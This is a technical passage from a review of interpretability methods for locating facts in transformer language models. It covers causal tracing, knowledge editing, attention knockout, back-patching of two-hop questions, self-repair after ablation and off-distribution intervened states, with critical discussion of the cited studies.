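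ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was hardly any variation within a layer for tracing to explain. That may account for these particular figures, but tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2%, although over 40% was left to explain.

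They also addressed the objection that tracing restored five layers at once while ROME edits one. Fine-tuning five adjacent layers, or using MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, did not make editing success match the tracing results any better. Restricting the analysis to facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either.

Planting a false fact might be the wrong test, because it need not affect the true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model says when the subject is noisy. Tracing didn't predict the success of these edits much better. The relation was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the same noise used in tracing. Even then, tracing added only about 3% to the explained variance in editing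 success, and it was still best to ignore the tracing results and edit an early-to-middle layer.

The most convincing defence of tracing is that it locates information in the state, whereas editing changes weights. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if layer 12 normally writes "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can write "Paris" strongly enough to override it, and so can an edit at layer 17 if the final token has not yet read the answer. Hase and colleagues propose much the same explanation, suggesting that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They find this surprising because earlier work had shown that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers seriously damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study in which reordering layers made little difference.

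If tracing and editing test different things, as this defence holds, then tracing's failure to predict editing results doesn't count against it, but ROME's success doesn't support it either. Tracing then supports a claim about when the state at the subject contains what the answer needs, but ROME's success no longer confirms the further claim about storage in the weights. The two methods do still agree on the choice of token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at others. Hase and colleagues caution that nobody had yet checked this for individual facts. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and from models of at most 6 billion parameters.

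### Moving weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (April 2026) offers a way to test storage without writing anything new into the model. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version of it with further training in some skill. The experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, copies the trained weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron into the base model, and measures how much of the difference between the two models this restores. Because the skill in the study is following instructions, which a single answer token can't capture, the measure is the similarity $\mathcal F$ between an internal state of the model and a direction that represents the instruction:

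$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathcal F(\text{base with } c\text{'s trained weights},x) - \mathcal F(\text{base},x)}{\mathcal F(\text{trained},x) - \mathcal F(\text{base},x)}\right].$$

The same formula works for activations if one copies component $c$'s activation rather than its weights, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared on one scale. This was not possible with tracing and ROME. A component can have a large effect in activations only because it collects the output of earlier components, even if further training hardly changed its own weights. *Weight Patching* reports that components in shallow layers carry the difference made by further training in their weights, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route the resulting signal, and later components turn it into text.

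That supports the distinction between state and weights for instruction following, but not for facts. The method can only find weights that differ between the two models. To use it on the Space Needle example, one would need two closely related models, only one of which has learned which city the Space Needle is in.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reverse the order of tracing and editing by editing a fact first and using the edit to find the components involved. They used MEMIT on layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B to change the model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, then compared how the model reached its answer before and after the edit. For the comparison, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that replaces the MLPs and represents their computation with more readable features. Features related to Paris disappeared mainly at the prompt's final token,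 in layers 15 to 25. New features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10 and at the final token in late layers.

The new features at the subject are in the layers that MEMIT edited, so their depth reflects the experimenters' choice of layers at least as much as anything about the fact. Two features at the subject also appeared in unrelated edits, one of them in 12 of 25, and Friedman and Song suspect that these two track the editing itself. They had not retrained the transcoder, and it described the edited model less well on the prompts that the edit affected.

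They then tested the features in the unedited model. Switching on the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features picked by overall influence on the answer. Suppressing the vanished features lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for features picked by influence. When they excluded features that changed at least as much on unrelated prompts, picking by influence suppressed the old answer better. The edit therefore helps to find features that can produce "Rome" but is little help in finding those that produced "Paris", which are the ones relevant to where the original fact was stored. Friedman and Song list the finding of Hase and colleagues among the limitations of their method. As of 2026, tracing still provides usable evidence about states, but editing has not provided the missing evidence about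 where facts are stored.

### Freezing the entity

Tracing finds the layers at which inserting a clean state into a damaged run best restores the correct answer. Hochman and colleagues instead ask how much processing the name needs in an otherwise normal run. Their 2026 study tests LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly in a single token.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the experimenters first freeze the name's tokens at their initial vectors. If the model no longer answers "German", they freeze the tokens after the next layer instead, moving up one layer at a time until the answer returns. The layer where it returns is the earliest sufficient layer, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

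They then look for layers below 9 that they can skip for the name. They feed Merkel's initial vectors straight into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with the states of "Bill Gates", so any token that attends to the name in those layers gets Gates's states. Layer 4 is the highest layer where this works, so it becomes the first step of the path. With a jump into layer 5, the model answers "English". They next feed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8, the highest layer that still works. At each stage, the model has to answer correctly both when the layers above run freely and when the name is frozen from layer 9 onwards. The search ends at layer 9, or sooner if freezing the name after the latest step already gives "German".

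To find an alternative path, they remove the limit at the earliest sufficient layer and let jumps go as far up as the model allows. The averages are below, with the initial vectors counted as one step in each path length.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
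| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Both models usually need several layers to retrieve the name. Hochman and colleagues also stress that the paths skip layers. This describes Qwen well, but two thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip none, and the average there is only 0.7 skipped layers. The alternative paths skip many more, averaging 6.46 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen.

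When there is an alternative path, a layer can be necessary on one path but not on another. Layer 4 is necessary on Merkel's path as long as the name skips the other layers, but a longer path may do without it. For about a third of the prompts, the experimenters could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. There are probably more such paths, since the search always takes the longest available jump and doesn't try all combinations.

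Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model uses the deeper alternative paths in an ordinary run. These paths may show only what the layers can do when an experimenter blocks the usual path, much as other components can take over when one is disabled. Their depth also depends on which state fills the skipped layers. When that was the latest state of Merkel's own name instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen, about three to four layers later than with Gates's, though their lengths barely changed. The main paths ended at the same layers in both versions, but this is limited evidence that the choice of state doesn't affect them, because the search could not go past the earliest sufficient layer in either version.

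### What an early freezing point means

An average freezing point between layers 4 and 5 in LLaMA seems very early compared with a tracing peak at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL, but the two results come from different models and different tests. Freezing succeeds if the model's top answer stays the same, so later layers could still strengthen "German" without affecting the result. Freezing a name also preserves everything computed before the freeze, including any information already passed from the name to other tokens.

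Hochman and colleagues put the name's state from the earliest sufficient layer into all the layers above and used Gates's states everywhere below. LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In roughly half of the cases, then, the "sufficient" state was not sufficient by itself, because the answer also depended on information that had passed from the name to other tokens in earlier layers. When the same state was copied into every layer, LLaMA still failed in 37.0% of cases and Qwen in 62.65%. Presumably the other tokens need the name's early states in the early layers, and a more processed state can't replace them.

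They interpret the freezing point as the layer after which the attribute is fully available at the name. The test alone doesn't establish this, because the state at "Merkel" might by then only identify her, with "German" retrieved at the final token in a later layer. They also inserted states from along the path into another prompt to check whether the model could spell out the entity's full name. It succeeded on only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because a state could identify Merkel to later layers without letting the model write her name in a different prompt. Freezing the final token as well, or blocking it from attending to the name at chosen layers, could settle the question.

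Hochman and colleagues suggest that the paths may explain why editing succeeds where tracing finds little, though they did not edit any weights. If a name has to go through several transformations, an edit can work by changing any necessary one, whether or not the edited layer holds the fact. Edits should then succeed more often at layers on a fact's path than at layers the path skips, which would be fairly easy to test. The results from GPT-J already seem hard to reconcile with this prediction. ROME scored above 96% on average even at layers 17, 21 and 25, far beyond the point where LLaMA and Qwen usually finish transforming the name. Unless GPT-J is very different, those edits can't all be changing a necessary transformation of the name. They probably write the new answer into a finished state, which the final token then reads. This is closer to the overriding that Hase and colleagues proposed.

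### Flat profiles

Patching the donor's state gave the same answer at every step of network H, because that network holds the digit throughout. The design of an experiment can also guarantee such a flat curve, which can't show when an event occurs. Suppose the subject is a single token and the experimenter adds noise only to that token. Restoring its initial vector removes all the corruption, so the answer recovers fully however the model processes the vector afterward. The effect of restoring the token stays at 1 in later layers until information about the subject reaches another token.

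Errors in code can produce the same pattern. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models a question followed by either the right or a wrong answer token, such as "911" or "999" for the emergency number in the United States. He copied the state at one layer from the run with the right token into the run with the wrong one. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1.0 at every depth, starting with the first layer, and averaged 1.38 on easier control questions. The July 2026 revision of the paper attributes this to a fault in the patching code, which took the source state for that model from the wrong place, so that every layer received nearly finished information from the end of the network. Marín has excluded the result until he can repeat the experiment, and it is not evidence of how StableLM-2 works.

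In this design, a valid patch at the first layer might bring back the answer, although Marín says it cannot and so treats full recovery there as a sign of the error. The two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing the whole state at that token removes every difference between them, whichever layer is patched. Correct code would then give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, which would not localise anything either. An average recovery of 1.38, however, does point to a fault.

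The same reasoning makes the results for the other two models hard to interpret. Average recovery was close to zero at all depths in LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B it reached 0.32 on the hardest questions, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín takes this to mean that patching single layers fails to localise the effect, and he leaves open whether many layers produce the effect together or the method misses a single site. But if the patches did cover the last token's whole state, these values should also have been 1, so the code for these models is worth checking too. A simple check is to copy a run's states back into that same run. The output should not change, but with the misplaced source in StableLM-2 it almost certainly would have.

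## Blocking and re-timing the flow of information between tokens

Restoring or freezing a token's state shows what later steps can get from it, but not at which layers the information moves to another token. In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, so an experimenter can look for those layers by blocking one token's attention to another for a few layers at a time. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this technique, called attention knockout, to trace how a fact reaches the output.

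### Attention knockout

The experimenter blocks the token at position $r$ from attending to the token at position $c$ by setting the attention score for that pair to $-\infty$ in every head of the chosen layers. After the softmax, the attention weight on $c$ is zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. Token $r$ retains any information it received from $c$ before those layers, and other tokens can still attend to $c$ throughout.

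Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". They blocked attention from the last token, "by", to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other earlier tokens ("is owned"), which they take to express the relation. They applied the block across a window of 9 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. Blocking the relation tokens lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45% at the layers where it had the largest effect. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop occurred in later layers, from the middle to the upper part of the network.

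Blocking the relation in an early window causes a drop even though the last token can read the relation again once the window closes, so a later reading can't make up for the lost one. Blocking the relation in the upper layers does less damage, presumably because the last token already holds the information it needs. The last token can do without access to the subject in the early layers, but not in later ones.

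Geva and colleagues combined this result with other interventions to describe three stages. Early MLPs add information about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the prompt's last token, and finally attention copies the matching attribute there from the subject's state. To test the first stage, they zeroed ten consecutive MLP outputs at the subject's last token. They then converted the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 into a ranking of vocabulary words and measured what share of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% without the early MLPs, but by less than 30% without the attention sublayers.

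For the last stage, they looked at what the attention sublayers add at the prompt's last token. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top-ranked word in at least one of these additions, and blocking the subject cut this to 30.2%. In the subject's own state, the answer's average rank was only about 1,000, so attention seems to select the answer instead of just copying it. Freezing left open whether the finished state of "Angela Merkel" contains "German" or only identifies her. These results suggest something in between, where the name's state holds many attributes and the last token retrieves one. However, ranking vocabulary words is only an approximate way to read a state, and it may miss an answer that is there in another form.

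The order of the two drops was much the same for windows of 1 to 21 layers, except that in GPT-2, blocking the relation in any single layer had no noticeable effect. Information about the relation therefore probably reaches the last token over several layers. The drop from blocking the subject came at the same depth whether the subject was at the start of the prompt or later, so the stages don't simply follow the order of the words.

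The sizes of the drops are less reliable. Blocking the prompt's first token did substantial damage whatever word it was. When Geva and colleagues left that token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 then caused a drop of less than 5% instead of about 20%. Rescaling of the remaining attention weights may be part of the reason. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to the last token itself, blocking the first token raises the subject's share to 0.75.

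### Detours through other tokens

Knockout blocks only direct attention between two tokens, so information can still travel between them through a third. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, blocking attention from "by" to the subject still allows "owned" to copy information from the subject at layer 5 and "by" to copy it from "owned" at layer 10. Widening the window of blocked layers does not prevent this.

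To test whether information about the subject travels through the relation tokens, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) prevented all of them except the last from reading the subject. The right answer then ranked lower among the words that certain attention heads promoted when reading from the relation tokens, so these tokens must normally carry some of the fact. The "relation" drop in a knockout curve can therefore partly reflect the loss of information about the subject.

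A result from Geva and colleagues limits how much this matters in GPT-2. They froze what attention could read from the relation tokens at its value after layer 1, when these tokens had been able to read the subject only once. The attention sublayers still produced the answer in 59% of prompts, not far below the usual 68.2%. A more direct test would block the relation tokens from reading the subject in every layer and then repeat the original knockout.

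### Other languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on three models, in English and up to ten other languages depending on the model. XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models like GPT. mT5 has an encoder that processes the whole prompt and a decoder that reads the encoder's output while writing the answer. The late drop for the subject recurred in all three, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports it in state-space models too.

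The relation did not reliably arrive first. In XGLM, blocking the tokens outside the subject did the most damage in early layers but still did some in the final layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked twice, once in early layers and once in late ones. Besides the relation, these tokens indicate the language of the answer and may hold part of the subject's information, so a late peak does not necessarily mean that the relation arrives late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot trace the relation's path.

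They therefore copied the last token's state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer. Suppose the state from "The capital of France is" is copied into "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model outputs "Berlin", the state already carries the relation but not the answer, and if it outputs "Paris", the state carries the answer. To separate the relation from the language, they copied the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is". The output "París", with the Spanish spelling, means the English state supplied the relation while the Spanish prompt still determined the language.

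In XGLM and EuroLLM, states from the middle layers often gave this kind of answer, and states from somewhat later layers also made the model answer in English. The last token therefore received the relation first, then the language, and then the answer. The knockout curves had obscured this order. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same depth. Fierro and colleagues suggest that reading in stages is unnecessary in mT5 because its decoder can read the same final encoder states at every layer.

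In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a different order for Llama-3.2-3B, which they tested in six languages. They mostly read the last token's state by ranking vocabulary words. At layer 16, the English word for the relation ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in the other languages. Correct English answers began to rank first at layer 15 and did so most often at layer 21, so the two stages overlap. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually appeared earlier, and the Japanese one replaced it only in the last layers.

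In this account, the model finds the answer before it settles the language. Fierro and colleagues saw little sign of this, because a copied state rarely produced its own answer in the other prompt's language. An intervention by Lu and colleagues gives the account some support. At layer 21, they added the average difference between the model's states on translation prompts and on factual prompts. Among cases where the model had found the right English answer, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.56% to 67.74%. The late layers can evidently turn an English answer into another language, but this doesn't show that they normally do, and the two studies used different models.

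### Copying a later state into an earlier layer

An experimenter can also make information available earlier than usual. Researchers have tried this mainly on two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model first has to find the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. *Patchscopes* (2024) copied states between layers to correct Vicuna 13B's answers to such questions. Copying into layers 6 to 16 worked best and into late layers worked poorly, but only 46 questions met the study's conditions.

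In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models, using 202 to 595 questions for each that the model failed even though it could answer both hops separately. To locate the hops, they copied states into an unrelated prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. The first hop's answer, Lennon, typically became readable at "Imagine" in the early layers, and the second's, Ono, at the final "is" in the middle to upper layers. If the second hop starts only in the upper layers, it may need facts that only the lower layers can supply, and the computation has already passed those layers.

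They tested this idea with back-patching, which runs the model twice on the same question. In the first run, the experimenter records one token's state after a later layer, such as layer 20. In the second, that state replaces the same token's state after an earlier layer, such as layer 8. Layers 9 to 20 then process it again, and the model continues to its answer. Biran and colleagues did this separately for the last token of "Imagine" and for "is", and counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The table also shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable, among questions where it was readable.

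| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, correct questions | Bridge readable, failed questions | Rescued via "Imagine" | Rescued via "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

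Biran and colleagues conclude that these questions probably fail because the model resolves the first hop too late. The layer at which the bridge became readable gives this mixed support. It was later for the failed questions in four of the six models, though by just 0.2 layers in one of them, and earlier in the other two.

They also report that information usually reached the last token earlier when the model answered incorrectly, perhaps before the first hop was complete. They detected this partly with knockout, using a window of seven layers. But they counted any change in the generated text as an effect for questions the model got wrong, and only the loss of the right answer for questions it got right. The looser criterion could by itself produce earlier detections.

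### Hundreds of attempts per question

A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If back-patching only disturbed the model at random, and each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer, at least one pair would succeed on 39% of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, since neighbouring pairs give similar results, but the calculation shows why a correction rate of 32 to 66% is hard to interpret without a comparison. It is also less impressive that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct questions correct, because each counted as correct if just one pair preserved the right answer.

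One control would be to choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and measure the success rate on another. Lu and colleagues chose layer 21 for their intervention this way, using separate validation data. A second control would be to allow the same number of attempts with a sham intervention, such as copying in a state from an unrelated question. Biran and colleagues report neither control in their main text, though they say that back-patching would be practical only if one could select the layers in advance.

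Their map of the successful pairs offers some indirect evidence. For the final "is", copying from upper into lower layers worked best, as their account predicts, but a random disturbance would also tend to matter more in lower layers because more processing follows it. For "Imagine", the successful states came mostly from lower layers, where the first hop takes place. These copies may have given the model a second try at finding Lennon rather than more time to find his spouse.

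*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proper test. It always copied activations from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B, and used a trained classifier to choose which tokens to copy them for. On 1,024 two-hop questions, the success rate rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The classifier accepted almost every token, so in effect the model ran layers 9 to 15 twice on nearly the whole prompt.

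The net gain is about 6% of the questions that had failed, whereas Biran and colleagues rescued about 42% in the same model, counting any pair of layers that worked. The samples differ, because Jan and colleagues did not exclude questions whose separate facts the model didn't know. Their result is also less reliable because the classifier's training data came from the same 1,024 questions and they report no sham copies. Running the middle layers twice probably helps a little, but the much larger benefit is unproven.

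### Longer chains

The idea that models resolve hops in order through the layers also fits longer questions less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method of reading states to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the earlier work. But in four-hop questions on Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.61.

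Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. A question would then fail because recall or selection was too weak, even if neither came too late. Back-patching might help such a question simply by repeating the recall. The evidence for the reversed order comes from reading states out as text, and early states tend to produce noisy text that can name the right entity by accident. The four-hop result for Llama 3 still held after Liu and colleagues filtered out suspect outputs.

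### Later layers that never learned the fact

"Too late" can mean that too few layers remain, or that the remaining layers can't supply the fact. To separate the two, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Training also included two-hop questions, but only ones built from 95% of the facts. The model then answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when both facts came from that 95%, and over 80% of the time when only the second did. When the second fact came from the other 5%, accuracy stayed near zero, although the model could recall that fact on its own.

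A late bridge entity cannot explain these failures. Each question consists of an entity followed by two relations, and the bridge entity forms at the first relation by layer 5. That token cannot attend to the second relation, which comes after it, so its state at every layer is the same whether or not the second fact is a practised one. The model therefore has the same number of layers left to use the bridge entity in both cases.

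The knockout experiments blocked attention in a window of three layers. For a single fact, blocking the relation's attention to the entity prevented a correct answer when applied in the lower layers but made little difference in layers 6 to 8. For a two-hop question, blocking the second relation's attention to the first did almost nothing in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The model thus looks up a single fact in its lower layers, and its upper layers only pass on the result. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must do the second look-up themselves, which they have never learned to do for a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

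Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further. They collected layer-5 states for entities and relations, fed pairs of these states straight into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answers for the unpractised facts. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. Accuracy improved substantially on two-hop questions the model had previously failed, although it had still not practised any two-hop question with those facts. Some improvement is unsurprising because the new task closely resembles the second hop, but the improvement did not require an earlier first hop or more layers.

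A cruder version fed the facts' initial token vectors into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers on them. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for questions with a practised first fact and an unpractised second one, but reached only about 4% when both facts were unpractised. When only the first was unpractised, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of the model, which makes it a looped transformer, worked better overall.

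Zhang and colleagues did not try back-patching, and it might well fail in their ordinary model. The bridge entity's state at layer 5 has a cosine similarity of about −0.003 with the state of that entity's token after layer 1, so the lower layers may be unable to use the layer-5 state. If a proper control confirms that back-patching works in large language models, their early layers must be able to use at least some states from much later layers.

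## What the network does after the intervention ends

After a gate closes, the remaining steps run as usual, but on an altered state. They may compensate for what the experimenter removed, making an important step look unimportant. They may also go wrong because training never exposed them to such a state, making a step look important even if the answer didn't depend on it. Either effect can distort a timing curve.

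### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on a different prompt. They then measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer in two ways. The total effect is the change when every later component can respond, and the direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept its original output.

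For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later components lose an input that they normally use. For example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the same answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this backup behaviour despite being trained without dropout, a method of randomly disabling parts of a network that an earlier study had suggested as the cause.

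Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects. Suppose an attention head adds 2 logits to the right answer. An experimenter removes it, and later components then add 1.5 logits more than before. The answer's logit falls by only 0.5, so the head seems to contribute a quarter of what it does:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5 .$$

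Now suppose that a head near the end of the network also adds 2 logits, but no later components can compensate, so removing it causes a drop of the full 2 logits. A plot of the drop by layer would make the late head look four times as important as the early one, although both add the same amount.

A constant correction factor won't fix such a plot. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from Pythia-410M and found, across 5,000 tokens of ordinary text, that the amount of repair after removing the same head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

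Some of the repair doesn't need a later layer at all. Before a model converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a factor $S$ proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

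If the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the two terms are +0.30 and −0.51, so the head appears to contribute 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest.

Compensation can also follow attention knockout. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three items, such as cities in a country. In the last layers, the final token's attention to itself normally raises the logits of all three answers. When Yan and Jia blocked this attention in every layer, the late MLPs raised the answers' logits more than before, with the largest increase for the answer due next. They say this suggests a backup mechanism. The MLPs might instead have been partly counteracting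 the attention signal all along, and rescaling could account for some of the rise if the block reduced the norm of the final state.

### Backup or released opposition

Removing head A can cause the same drop of 0.5 logits in two quite different networks. In both, A adds 2 logits to the right answer and the rest of the network adds 3. In the first, a later component B contributes nothing while A is present and adds 1.5 logits when A is missing. In the second, a later component E always subtracts three quarters of whatever A adds.

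| | Answer's logit, network with B | Answer's logit, network with E |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5 | 3.5 |
| Without A | 4.5 | 3 |
| Without the later component | 5 | 5 |
| Without both | 3 | 3 |

In the network with B, A supplies 2 of the 5 logits, and removing A alone understates this contribution. In the network with E, 0.5 logits is a fair measure of what A adds to the output, because E cancels the rest in every ordinary run and no component compensates when A is removed. Removing A together with the other component distinguishes the two networks, because it lowers the output by 2 logits in the network with B and by 0.5 in the network with E.

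Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally opposition like E's, which the ablation releases. They had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these neurons' signal, the researchers changed it by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a neuron's activation alone, 0 puts it midway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 gives it the opposite version's value. A backup component that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat at first and then rise. One that always opposes the signal in proportion should follow a straight line,

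$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the later component's contribution to the right verdict and a negative $\gamma_r$ means opposition.

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These proportions don't describe the models as a whole, because they chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The lines fitted well, and those fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Changing one or two neurons probably affects the state's length less than removing a whole head does, which may explain the difference.

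Opposition in ordinary runs seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families. In the first two thirds of these models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction grew or shrank almost linearly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing output, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the output, it would not have done this, unless it writes in that direction anyway. Some genuine backup therefore probably exists alongside the opposition. It is hard to say how much, because Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that don't occur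 in normal use.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to calculate a component's direct contribution to the answer, before later steps react. In the example above, this gives 2 logits for A whether or not anything compensates. But it also gives 2 in the network with E, where most of A's contribution never reaches the output. A more serious problem for timing is that a component can be essential without contributing directly to the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. This measure misses information that still has to move to another token.

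Experimenters can also run the intervention while holding later components at their original values. Holding all of them has the same drawback as the direct effect. In network H, the six-step example that adds 3 at step 5, holding step 5 at its original output would leave the answer at 5 regardless of any change to step 3. Holding only the components suspected of compensating is better, but experimenters have to find them first. For one head, Rushing and Nanda found that no single last-layer neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Holding just the normalisation factor is much easier and removes the rescaling effect, but leaves every other form of repair in place.

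To stop a backup component from responding when another component is removed, an experimenter has to control the indirect routes between them as well as the direct connection. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. Removing these heads made certain later heads contribute more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to those later heads did not have this effect. The later heads must therefore respond at least partly to changes that arrive through other components.

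If the gate is widened to include the backup, nothing has to be held. In the network with B, removing A and B together reveals the full 2 logits. Like any wider window, the wider gate is less precise. It may also remove work unrelated to compensation, and further backups may lie beyond it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes a backup response in Pythia-410M that kept growing as the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one. The alternative layer paths for entity names raise a similar difficulty, as do looped transformers in which later passes restore a concept an experimenter has overwritten.

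### States the network never produces

Wider gates and held components also take the network further from its normal operation. Even zeroing a single neuron can do this. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the distinction between them. Setting it to 0 moves it past the false value, to three times that value's distance from the midpoint. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, this is a dose of −3 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and triples its size, and +3 for the false one, which triples the signal without reversing it.

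Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far intervened states depart from natural ones. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states. They tested three methods on language models:

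- adding the average difference between two conditions to a state;
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it;
- swapping a learned set of directions between runs, a method called distributed alignment search.

All three exceeded the baseline. Copying natural values doesn't prevent this if one copies only part of a state. Suppose natural states have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

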